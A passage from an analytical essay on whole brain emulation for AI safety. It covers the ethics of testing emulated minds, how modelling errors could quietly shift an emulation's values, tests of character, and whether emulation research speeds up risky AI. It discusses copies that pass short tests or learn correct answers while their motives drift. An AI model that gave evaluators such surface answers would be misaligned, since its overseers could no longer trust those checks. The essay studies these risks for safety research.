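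It isn't obvious whose values such an experiment would reveal. A copy that had spent ten years in a simulated room might have changed in ways its original would reject, and agreement between copies of one person might reflect only their shared upbringing. This use seems more plausible for slow decisions about the long-term future than for an emergency. The LessWrong essay does not assess that longer-term role, so its objections are weaker there.

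### The cost to the emulations themselves

An accurate emulation would report pain, fear and hope for the same internal reasons as the original person. This makes its reports harder to dismiss than a language model's, which might only reflect what people write. Some theories of consciousness still give grounds to dismiss them. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to a system's physical structure and implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost none, however human its behaviour. But anyone who wants to use an emulation because it has human motives should take seriously the possibility that it also has human feelings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) similarly notes that emulations might be safer because they resemble human cognition, and that this resemblance also raises serious ethical problems if they turn out to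 be conscious.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company creates by combining scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she has hardly any coherent thoughts. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Once she can think clearly, the company deceives her into believing she has escaped and gives her chances to harm people. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. The company also finds that she does some office work best if she believes she has just had a nap and a pleasant holiday.

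Bradley and Saad argue that the company would wrong Emma in ten ways: by creating, destroying, hurting, deceiving, brainwashing, spying on, exploiting, confining and stunting her, and by denying her any political voice. The company would do many of these wrongs to test versions that it deleted long before it had a product. Deleting them would be hard to justify as self-defence, because the early versions were too confused to threaten anyone and the company had created the later danger itself.

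The amount of testing in the story is far beyond what anyone could do soon. Emma experiences about 10 million years in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would take about a million copies running at once, and some 20 billion H100s. The story is set around 2080, when computers may be much better, and Bradley and Saad don't present it as a forecast. Most of the wrongs in the story would still be wrong if done to one emulation for a week.

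Copying a single volunteer accurately would avoid much of what happens to Emma, because the builders wouldn't have to create a coherent person out of an average or train human motives into it. They would still have to make early versions to test their methods, and some of these might be confused or in pain and unable to say so. Even the successful versions would need long tests. Running 50 of them for ten simulated years each would add up to 500 years of experience. Builders could turn off circuits known to produce pain, but an emulation without them would be a poorer test of whether the copy was accurate.

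Bradley and Saad give three reasons to doubt that the company could make up for the harm by giving Emma a good life afterwards. Companies under commercial pressure probably wouldn't pay for it. Compensation doesn't erase a wrong, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise wouldn't entitle you to steal from her. Pleasure given to a later version of Emma does nothing for an earlier version that the company has already deleted.

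Consent is a better answer. A volunteer could agree before the scan to testing, resets and deletion, and an accurate copy would remember agreeing. Some people might be willing. In a 2009 survey cited by Shulman, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive having their body destroyed and an exact copy made elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. But a copy could change its mind, as participants in medical trials are entitled to do, and a damaged test version might not understand what the volunteer had agreed to. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) mentions another worry, that your mind might run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have your interests at heart. This worry is greater if you believe the copy would be you.

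Respecting a copy's right to withdraw would weaken the case that emulations are safe, because much of that case depends on testing copies without their knowledge, returning them to saved states and deleting those that fail. If an emulation had the rights of an employee, its operators would have to rely largely on interviews, references and ordinary supervision, as employers do now. An accurate emulation would present this conflict between rights and safety from the first day. Trained models may one day present it too, and Bradley and Saad extend their argument to them.

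The question will come up with animals before people, since builders will test their methods on mice and perhaps monkeys. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. On that principle, an experiment that would be cruel to a real mouse would need the same justification if researchers did it to an emulated one.

If a test emulation of a person failed, its builders could at least pause and store the copy instead of deleting it. At about $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 2.7-petabyte copy would cost roughly $650,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of running it. The copy might then be repaired later, but someone would still have to decide whether to wake it and who would be responsible for it in the meantime.

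## What happens to a person's values if the emulation is slightly wrong?

The safety case for emulation depends on copying a person's motives as well as their intelligence. An error that left the copy as clever as the original but unable to feel guilt would be dangerous, and harder to notice than one that made it less useful by making it slower or more forgetful. Drugs and brain damage sometimes cause this loss of guilt in people whose intelligence is intact, and these cases give some idea of which details an emulation has to get right.

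### Drugs that change what people want

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, overeat or seek sex compulsively. In 2010 Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 randomly selected patients at clinics in the United States and Canada and found at least one of these disorders in 17.1% of the patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study, but a drug company has little reason to exaggerate a side effect.

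Parkinson's drugs, rather than the disease itself, seem to cause the impulse control symptoms. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people and found similar rates of these symptoms in both groups.

*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed patients for up to five years. Among patients with no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who took dopamine agonists developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never took them. Higher doses and longer treatment each increased the risk. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, had no strong link with the disorders. An emulation with the right overall level of dopamine could therefore still go wrong if it gave some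 receptors the wrong sensitivity.

A single dose of a drug can also change how much people care about hurting someone. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, had healthy volunteers choose between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of mild electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. Leaving out a term for loss aversion, their model gives a choice that adds money m and shocks s the value

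(1 − κ) · m − κ · s,

so a volunteer accepts a shock only for at least κ/(1 − κ). One dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin signalling, raised the price of a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p, and the price of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p. Volunteers who took a placebo put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own. Those who took levodopa did not, though this effect was weaker. Neither drug changed how much pain the volunteers could stand.

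If the serotonin effect also works in reverse, an emulation with slightly too little serotonin signalling would hurt people for less money than the original person would, while still seeing, remembering and reasoning normally.

### Intelligence without guilt

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps produce social emotions such as compassion and shame. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six adults with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, but five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

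The researchers presented 50 imaginary situations to these six patients, to 12 healthy people, and to 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. In 13 of the situations, a horrifying act such as smothering one's own baby would save several other people. The patients' odds of endorsing the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If 40% of healthy people endorsed an act, that would mean about 76% of the patients did. Because there were only six patients, the true size of the effect is uncertain.

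Many philosophers would defend those answers, so the damage didn't necessarily make the patients' values worse. But it very probably changed their values, which an emulation is supposed to preserve. The patients' answers to the other 37 questions did not differ significantly from other people's. They too rejected selfish acts, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. An emulation with a similar fault could pass an ethics test made up of easy questions.

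*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such patients, reports that they also tend to judge an action by its outcome and overlook the intention behind it. That would be a serious weakness in an emulated guard, who might excuse someone who tried to cause harm and failed.

Prefrontal damage in infancy has worse effects. In 1999 neurologists in Iowa described two young adults with normal intelligence. One had been hit by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, and nobody noticed anything unusual until she was three. By her teens she was stealing, lying constantly and attacking people, and she never expressed guilt. The other had a tumour removed at three months. He had only mild difficulties in his first school years, but his behaviour became much worse after he left school. Both patients' siblings grew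 up in the same stable homes and behaved normally. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review that discusses these cases, reports that earlier injuries tend to cause milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning.

People injured as adults rarely behave this badly, probably because they had already learned how to treat others before the injury. The two Iowa patients seem never to have learned it. Their skin responded normally to a sudden loud noise, so they could react to something unpleasant. But in a card game, they never began to sweat slightly before a risky choice, as healthy people do, and they kept choosing the cards that lost money in the long run.

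An emulation of an adult would start with everything the adult had learned, so it might at first resemble the patients injured later in life. But if its emotional learning didn't work, it would face new situations for years without learning from the harm it caused.

### How much change people tolerate

Most disturbances leave a person's character recognisable. In 1997 Vining and colleagues studied 58 children who had lost most or all of one cerebral hemisphere in surgery for severe epilepsy, and were struck by how well they kept their personality and sense of humour. Pregnancy raises some hormones at least tenfold, but most women remain recognisably themselves. About half of the agonist users in Corvol's study had no disorder after five years. Millions of people take antidepressants without any obvious change in their values.

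This evidence is reassuring, but less so for an emulation than for a person. A living brain compensates for injury partly by changing its synapses, which an emulation may not be able to do properly. Surgery also leaves the remaining tissue working by the same rules as before, whereas a wrong setting for one receptor would affect every cell that carries it, more like a drug that never wears off. And the drugs in common use are an unusually safe sample, because regulators and doctors reject many of those with serious mental side effects, while nobody screens modelling errors in advance.

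### Wrong neuromodulator levels

An emulation that starts with the wrong level of serotonin or dopamine signalling might behave differently within hours, as Crockett's volunteers did. Builders could detect this if they had a sensitive enough test and the original person's score on it.

Compulsions can take much longer to appear. If 51.5% of people develop a disorder over 60 months at a steady monthly rate h, then

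1 − e^(−60h) = 0.515, so h ≈ 1.2% a month.

A month-long test would therefore nearly always miss a fault like this one. Builders would have to run a single emulation for about 21 simulated years to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Fifty copies would need only about five months each if their risks were independent, but copies of one person may all be prone to the disorder or all resistant. The calculation is rough, partly because some of the patients had taken agonists before the study began.

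Correcting the level may not be enough, because an emulation that learns will have formed habits in the meantime. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. But Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues report in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2024) that most affected patients still had a disorder at follow-up, though some may still have been taking the drugs. Unlike doctors, builders of an emulation can correct the level and restart from a state saved before the habits formed.

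### Wrong update rules

If the update rules are wrong, an emulation can begin with exactly the right character and lose it through experience. Suppose it assigns a value V to a bet and adjusts V after each result r. It adds α₊ · (r − V) when the result is better than expected and α₋ · (r − V) when it is worse. The bet wins £1 45% of the time and otherwise loses £1. Someone who learns equally from good and bad results settles on the bet's true average value, a loss of 10p. An emulation that learns half as much from bad results settles where

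0.45 · α₊ · (1 − V) = 0.55 · α₋ · (V + 1),

which gives V ≈ +24p. It would come to want a bet that loses money. Even a 20% weakness in learning from bad results would eventually make the bet look slightly attractive.

With α₊ = 0.01 and a starting value of −10p copied from the original, V rises above zero after about 48 bets on average, which takes 11 months if the emulation makes one such bet a week. In an interview on the first day, it would turn the bet down and give sensible reasons. The same thing could happen with lying or bullying if the emulation learned more from what it gained than from the other person's distress. Similarly, one proposed explanation for gambling in people who take dopamine agonists is that the drug keeps stimulating receptors after a loss, when a dip in dopamine would normally teach the brain to avoid the bet.

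A short interview also makes few social demands. The case report *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* suggests that the effects of early damage may become apparent only later in life, when social demands are greater. An emulation could likewise seem kind until it had authority, rivals or a reason to hide a mistake.

### Missing plasticity

A frozen emulation can't drift in this way. It would keep the values the person had at the time of the scan but have trouble acting on them. It couldn't remember a promise from earlier in the day or become more careful after hurting someone.

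The emulation's moral judgements might also change. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to both hippocampi were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person for the sake of many. This is the opposite of what Koenigs and colleagues found after prefrontal damage. But the hippocampus also helps people imagine scenes, so the change may have little to do with storing memories, and a frozen emulation might not show it.

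An emulation that can learn only some things could be more dangerous than one that can't learn at all. If it could learn skills but not guilt or fear, it would become more capable over the years without becoming more reluctant to cause harm.

### Filling gaps with machine learning

Builders who can't measure some part of the brain could train an artificial component to replace it. Some opponents of emulation research argue that every such component weakens the claim that an emulation inherits human values. It is easier to train a component to be useful than to train it to work like the human part, so the emulation may become more capable without becoming more human. They imagine a copy that behaves like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly becomes more alien as it learns by rules that no human brain uses.

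The argument is persuasive for components trained on the behaviour of the whole system, because very different internal workings can produce the same behaviour, as with Lappalainen's fly networks and the digital sphinx. If an emulation's motives depended on such a component, the trained emulation could be pleasant in conversation and still have any of several different characters.

Recordings of a person's behaviour could not remove much of this ambiguity. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at about 10 bits a word, produces roughly 3 billion bits in 50 years. By the earlier estimate, the strengths of the brain's synapses take about 8 × 10¹⁴ bits to describe, more than 250,000 times as much. Behaviour might be enough to fit a few thousand unknown settings, such as one receptor density for each cell type, but only if the settings affected something the person did. Most people never hold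 great power, so recordings of them couldn't be used to fit settings that affect behaviour only in that situation.

The argument is much weaker for a component fitted directly to the part it replaces, such as the ELM neuron, which imitates a detailed cell model. If such a substitute also matched a real cell to within the cell's own variability, including in sleep, under stress and on drugs, it would make no detectable difference to the rest of the brain, even if its internal arithmetic were unlike anything in biology. People with cochlear implants hear through an electronic device that replaces part of the ear, and nobody thinks this gives them inhuman values.

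Builders would need to be more careful with a fitted component that changes with experience, because its errors can accumulate. They would have to check how it changes over weeks as well as how it responds in a single trial. They don't yet have the recordings to do this for human synapses, so the opponents' argument applies most strongly to learned update rules. Training on behaviour is also a poor way to repair a copy that has failed a test of character, because it might teach the copy to give the right answers without restoring the motives behind them.

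### Checking a copy's character

Tests of skill would miss many of these faults, as the IQs of Koenigs's patients show. Asking the emulation about moral dilemmas isn't enough either. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that imaginary dilemmas have no consequences, and that patients with this kind of damage behave differently when real money is involved. They seemed unusually calculating in the dilemmas, but when another player in a game offered them an unfair share of some money, they seemed unusually angry. They were more likely than other people to refuse the offer, even though refusing left them with nothing.

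A better test would use real stakes, as Crockett's did. Each volunteer made 172 anonymous choices, knowing that the computer would later carry out one of them. Families also notice changes that tests miss, and Koenigs and colleagues used relatives' reports to rate their patients' empathy and guilt. An emulation's relatives could report on the same traits after talking with it over several months.

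Linssen and Koene note that people may try to make a good impression on tests, and that testers can look for inconsistent answers and check whether the two halves of a test agree. Builders would want many sessions with the original person before the scan, because a person's answers vary from day to day. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of s. After 50 sessions, the uncertainty in the person's average is

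s / √50 ≈ 0.14s.

Builders could test the emulation thousands of times, restoring its memory after each session, but they still couldn't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 0.28s. They would have only fifty sessions from the original for comparison, and they couldn't collect more after a destructive scan.

The scan also rules out the most useful comparison, which would be to follow the copy and the living original for years and see whether their values diverge. People's values change over ten years anyway, so without the original, builders can't know whether a copy that has become colder has a faulty update rule or has changed as the person would have. Being uploaded might also change someone, as Linssen and Koene expect, even if the model were perfect.

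Builders can check for some modelling errors by running two versions of the emulation in the same simulated surroundings, with different technical choices such as the number of compartments in each neuron. If the two versions' values diverge more than those of two runs of the same version, at least one model is wrong, since the experience of being uploaded can't explain the difference. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the models are right, because both might contain the same mistake.

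Builders could also test the emulation with a drug. Before the scan, the original could make Crockett's choices with and without a single dose of citalopram. Builders could then simulate the dose in the emulation and check whether the amount of money it would give up to spare a stranger pain rises by about as much as the original's did. An emulation that had only learned to imitate the person's usual answers would probably fail, because the test changes one part of the chemistry and measures the effect on a motive.

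Animals are the best substitute for the missing original when testing for slow drift. Researchers could scan mice from an inbred strain, keep their nearly identical littermates alive, and compare the emulations with the living animals for the rest of their lives. Giving both groups a dopamine agonist for months would show whether the emulated mice become as risk-seeking as the living ones, and at the same pace. But mice can't show whether an emulated person would still feel guilt after ten years in charge of others. Long runs of human emulations could reveal obvious cruelty or compulsion, but to judge subtler changes, builders would have to compare the emulations with living volunteers of a similar age and temperament.

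## Does research on the way to emulation raise or lower the risk from AI?

An emulation project would probably produce partial results for decades before it emulated a person. AI developers could use those results, and a system built to learn the way the brain does wouldn't necessarily have a person's motives. Emulation research could therefore make AI more dangerous even if a finished emulation would be safe. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethical and social questions out of their report, and much of the debate has taken place on internet forums.

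The worry is at least as old as a 2011 workshop that Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser later wrote up. Participants discussed whether work on emulation might first lead to neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why this could make emulation a bad goal even for someone who thought it the best outcome. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is E if emulation comes first, S if synthetic AI does, and N if neuromorphic AI does, with E the highest and N the lowest. If a push for emulation has a probability p of reaching it and otherwise ends in neuromorphic AI, the push is worthwhile only if

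p·E + (1 − p)·N > S, or p > (S − N) / (E − N).

With made-up values of 90%, 80% and 60%, p has to be above two-thirds. This assumes that the push determines which technology comes first. If trained AI arrives before either of the others, as now seems likely, brain research affects the risk mainly by speeding up or changing that AI.

### The argument from partial emulations

The fullest version of the worry is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum and LessWrong. It is very probably by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who posts as TsviBT. The argument runs roughly as follows:

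1. An emulation has to reproduce many different things that make human brains intelligent, and some are much harder to measure or model than others.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to reproduce some of them long before they can reproduce all of them.
3. Some of these partial brain emulations will be powerful, because a finished emulation would be powerful and its abilities won't all appear at the last step.
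4. AI developers will get hold of the partial emulations and use machine learning to fill in what is missing.
5. The resulting AI will be more capable but not reliably humane, since human values depend on getting nearly everything right.
6. Most emulation projects that make progress will stall partway.

Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as a partial emulation in this sense. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving almost the whole problem would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. This conclusion also depends on the belief that advanced AI would most likely wipe out humanity. Benson-Tilsen admits to not being a neuroscience expert and to having formed most of these opinions recently.

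Progress will probably be gradual, because the evidence on dendrites, astrocytes and learning rules suggests that researchers will understand some of them well before others. It is less certain that partial emulations will be powerful. Several already exist, and the fly models have not obviously made AI more capable. The best example of a useful one may be the ELM neuron, which Spieler and colleagues designed to imitate a pyramidal cell. They also tried it on standard machine-learning tests that require remembering long inputs. It did better than the classic Transformer, the design behind most language models, and scored over 70% on a very hard test where guessing scores 50%. A partial emulation can therefore supply a usable idea, but engineers had already scored much higher on that test with a design based on control theory rather than neurons.

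Benson-Tilsen thinks an emulation project would be too large and take too long to keep its discoveries secret. Copying the brain without understanding it wouldn't solve this, because the tools for copying a whole brain would also copy a piece of cortex, which someone else could train. Starting with mice wouldn't solve it either, because an AI developer could make the emulated mouse's cortex many times larger and train it.

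One commenter on the post replied that leaks hardly matter, because companies will build superintelligence anyway if AI research isn't banned, and couldn't use what leaked if it is. Benson-Tilsen answers that a ban can't easily stop small-scale theoretical work, so ideas from emulation research would make the ban harder to maintain. Benson-Tilsen's second answer is that the usual plan for emulation assumes an emulated person could do something existing AI can't, so the research would have to put a new ability into a computer. This is a good reply to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want emulations because they can trust them, for example as guards or treaty inspectors, who needn't be cleverer than existing AI.

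### How the level of detail changes the risk

If point neurons and fixed synapses were enough, builders could copy a brain without knowing what most of its circuits do, and the work would reveal little to AI developers about how brains learn. But the emulation could not keep learning. Benson-Tilsen expects an emulated person who lasts for only one minute to be about as useful as a language model.

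Some people hope to get more out of short-lived emulations by running many copies that pass work to one another. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that this would not work with copies that last two minutes, becomes plausible at five to ten hours, and would probably work with a month. A copy that runs very briefly has no time to understand a hard problem or to tell good work from bad. If these guesses are right, even a modestly useful emulation needs to form memories, and its builders need at least some of the update rules.

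Finding those rules would show how the brain learns, which is what AI developers would most like to know. For example, the plateau rule that Bittner and colleagues discovered lets a mouse's neuron learn to respond to a place after a single event. Learning from so few examples could be valuable in an AI system that has to keep learning after release.

Much of the chemistry that preserves a memory, such as the enzyme PKMζ, would be useless to an AI developer, because a computer can store a number without it. The risk depends on whether the brain's learning rule can be separated from this chemistry. If a short formula captures how synapses learn, emulation becomes easier, but anyone can put the formula into an AI system. If learning depends on the detailed behaviour of hundreds of proteins, both emulating the brain and using its learning method in AI are much harder.

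The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. In a reply to Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes points out that the fastest modern computer can't run a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 1972 video game Pong in real time. That is a good argument against simulating a brain molecule by molecule, but it's less convincing against using point neurons, which leave out the equivalent of the transistors and could probably run at human scale on existing chips.

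### Flourish

At least one well-funded company, Flourish, is looking for the brain's methods directly. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), drawing on a Wired report, says the round valued the company at $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included Alphabet's venture fund GV. Former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025.

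Flourish's stated aim is AI that uses much less power. It hopes to cut power use more than tenfold, and says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers think are a basic unit of the cortex. According to SiliconANGLE, Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices before then. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data that would "support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain, and says that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

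This is good evidence that AI developers would use whatever emulation research uncovered, but it is no evidence that the search will succeed, since investors often back ideas that fail. Flourish also reduces the harm from any new emulation project, because its $500 million is far more than the tens of millions that emulation research probably receives each year. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if such a group had already found the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project could add little danger and might be worth racing to finish.

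Some people who want emulations also hope for this kind of transfer. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI but is now less sure it would help, given how fast AI is developing. Schons now describes brain models partly as a tool for studying computational solutions found in nature so that people can use them elsewhere.

### Has brain research helped AI before?

An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, mostly written by an AI model, sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they owe to neuroscience. Only two owe it a lot: the artificial neural network and the convolutional network, which processes images in a way loosely based on the visual cortex. Another five, including attention, have a weak connection to neuroscience. The other 13, including backpropagation (the standard method of training a network) and the Transformer,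 have none.

Even the artificial neuron was only loosely based on biology. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1940s model behind it "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't yet discovered much worth taking. A successful emulation project would change that, so the historical record is a weak guide to how such a project would affect AI.

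The same appendix estimates how much an extra $100 million for emulation would speed up AI. Let s be neuroscience's share of AI progress, N the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience, and M the extra money. Over T years, neuroscience brings AI forward by about sT years. The extra money is a fraction M/(NT) of all the spending in that time, so it brings AI forward by

sT · M/(NT) = s · M/N years.

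With s at 3% and N at about $1.4 billion, this comes to 0.8 days. The essay gives a range of 0.2 to 4 days and calls the effect essentially negligible.

The estimate assumes that emulation research is as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience. It might be much more useful, because an emulation project would be trying to reproduce what makes brains intelligent. If it were ten times as useful, the estimate would rise from 0.8 days to eight. The spending figure is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the essay puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year, which would raise the original estimate to 2.2 days.

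One reason the essay gives for a low s is that AI companies would spend more on neuroscience if it helped them much. That is weak evidence, because companies can read published neuroscience without paying for it.

An average can also hide a small chance of a large effect. The essay considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea that brings AI forward by five years. If credit were divided in proportion to spending, the $100 million would have about a 1 in 700 chance of causing that jump, and its average effect would still be only two or three days.

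Whether a day is negligible depends on what the money achieves in return. By the essay's own estimate, $1 billion spent at the same rate would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.3 hundredths of a percentage point, so $100 million would lower it by 0.0003 percentage points. The 0.8 days would cancel this benefit if an extra year to prepare for advanced AI lowered the risk by as little as

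0.0003 / (0.8/365) ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

Most people who worry enough about AI to want emulations would expect a year to be worth more than that. On these figures, the investment does slightly more harm than good. Both figures are guesses, but the benefit is so small that the harm can't be ignored.

If trained AI keeps progressing rapidly, the harm is smaller. Research can't bring AI forward by five years if AI is only four years away, and a discovery about the cortex would take time to turn into a working system. During a long halt to AI development, companies couldn't simply train larger models, so a new learning method that ran on modest computers could be the easiest way round the halt. The 0.8-day estimate is therefore least reliable during a halt, which is also when emulation would be most valuable and the only time people have a strong reason to fund it.

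### Mapping the circuits behind motives

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) thinks faster progress in mapping brain wiring would make the arrival of advanced AI go better, because a complete wiring map, or connectome, would reveal much more about human motives than about human learning.

Byrnes thinks the cortex uses roughly the same learning method throughout. Researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and MICrONS, a large public dataset, maps the wiring of part of it. A wiring map of the whole brain, or connectome, would add little because it doesn't show how the brain learns. Innate drives instead depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, many of them in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Researchers characterise about ten groups a year, so finishing 3,000 would take 300 years.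 A connectome could help them choose which groups to study first.

In a 2025 study of loneliness, for example, Catherine Dulac's group reported that some neurons in the mouse hypothalamus become active when a mouse is isolated and others when it rejoins its companions. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a barrier but couldn't touch them still behaved as if they had been alone.

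An AI designer might use such findings to write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Byrnes argues that work on what to reward is unlikely to speed up AI, because developers can build a capable system without it. However, much more work is needed to get from a mouse's need for touch to a rule that makes an AI system care about people. A crude copy of a social drive might lead the system to seek signs of approval whether or not its behaviour helped anyone.

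Benson-Tilsen has two main objections. First, AI safety researchers have often said that their work would speed up AI only slightly, and funders have been bad at telling when this was true. Second, research that avoids the central questions about intelligence may be safe only because it is too shallow to solve alignment. In particular, it may not explain what keeps a mind's values stable as the mind changes. Byrnes replies that we don't ask for that kind of understanding before handing the world to the next generation. Benson-Tilsen answers that we already know the next generation will have human values, whereas an AI system's designers would have to give it those values.

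Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen agree on more than this exchange suggests. Byrnes accepts the post's main point about projects that aim at a true human emulation, and objects mainly to treating all brain research alike. Benson-Tilsen leans slightly toward thinking that connectomics alone could help. Their disagreement is partly about timing. Benson-Tilsen mostly wants to delay advanced AI, while Byrnes thinks a permanent delay is unrealistic and expects that a basic human connectome by 2040 or 2050 would help whoever is working on alignment then.

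Emulation researchers propose emulating a fly or a young zebrafish next. These animals have no mammalian cortex, so this work would probably reveal less about human intelligence than Flourish's study of cortical columns. The scanning and modelling tools would still carry over to larger brains.

### Benefits before a full emulation

Emulation research could also make AI safer before anyone finishes an emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience could lead to fast connections between brains and computers, which might help with alignment, but is sceptical that it would make AI more human-like. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault and colleagues, is more hopeful. Its proposals include training AI systems on brain recordings, working out what the brain's learning process rewards, and using neuroscience methods to interpret artificial neural networks.

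Researchers have tested the first of these proposals most directly in vision. Image-recognition networks make mistakes that people don't, such as misidentifying an object after a change to the image that is too small for a person to notice. In 2019, Li and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at photographs. They then trained a network to classify images while penalising it for treating two images as more or less alike than the mouse's brain did. The network did about as well as usual on clear images, did substantially better on noisy ones, and was harder to fool.

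In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the first stage of the primate visual cortex in front of an ordinary network. On a combined test of deliberate attacks and accidental damage to images, the resulting network did 18% better than the same kind of network without the addition, but only 3% better than the best existing methods. It also lost about four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

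Neither result required anything like an emulation. The 2020 study used a standard model of the visual cortex that was based on decades of recordings from single cells and included no connectome or dendrites. More detailed models might help more, but nobody has shown that they do.

Better vision also makes AI more useful in general, so these results improve capability as well as safety. Byrnes warns that researchers trying to make AI more powerful often describe their work, usually sincerely, as being about "robustness" or "controllability".

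Resisting altered pictures is also very different from having good motives. The mouse recordings came from the visual cortex, which has little to do with whether an animal cares about its companions. A more relevant experiment would train one model on recordings from people deciding whether to hurt a stranger for money, as in Crockett's study, and another on the same recordings with the brain activity shuffled between decisions. If the first model treated people better in situations that neither was trained on, the brain data would have given it information about human motives that it couldn't get from the choices alone.
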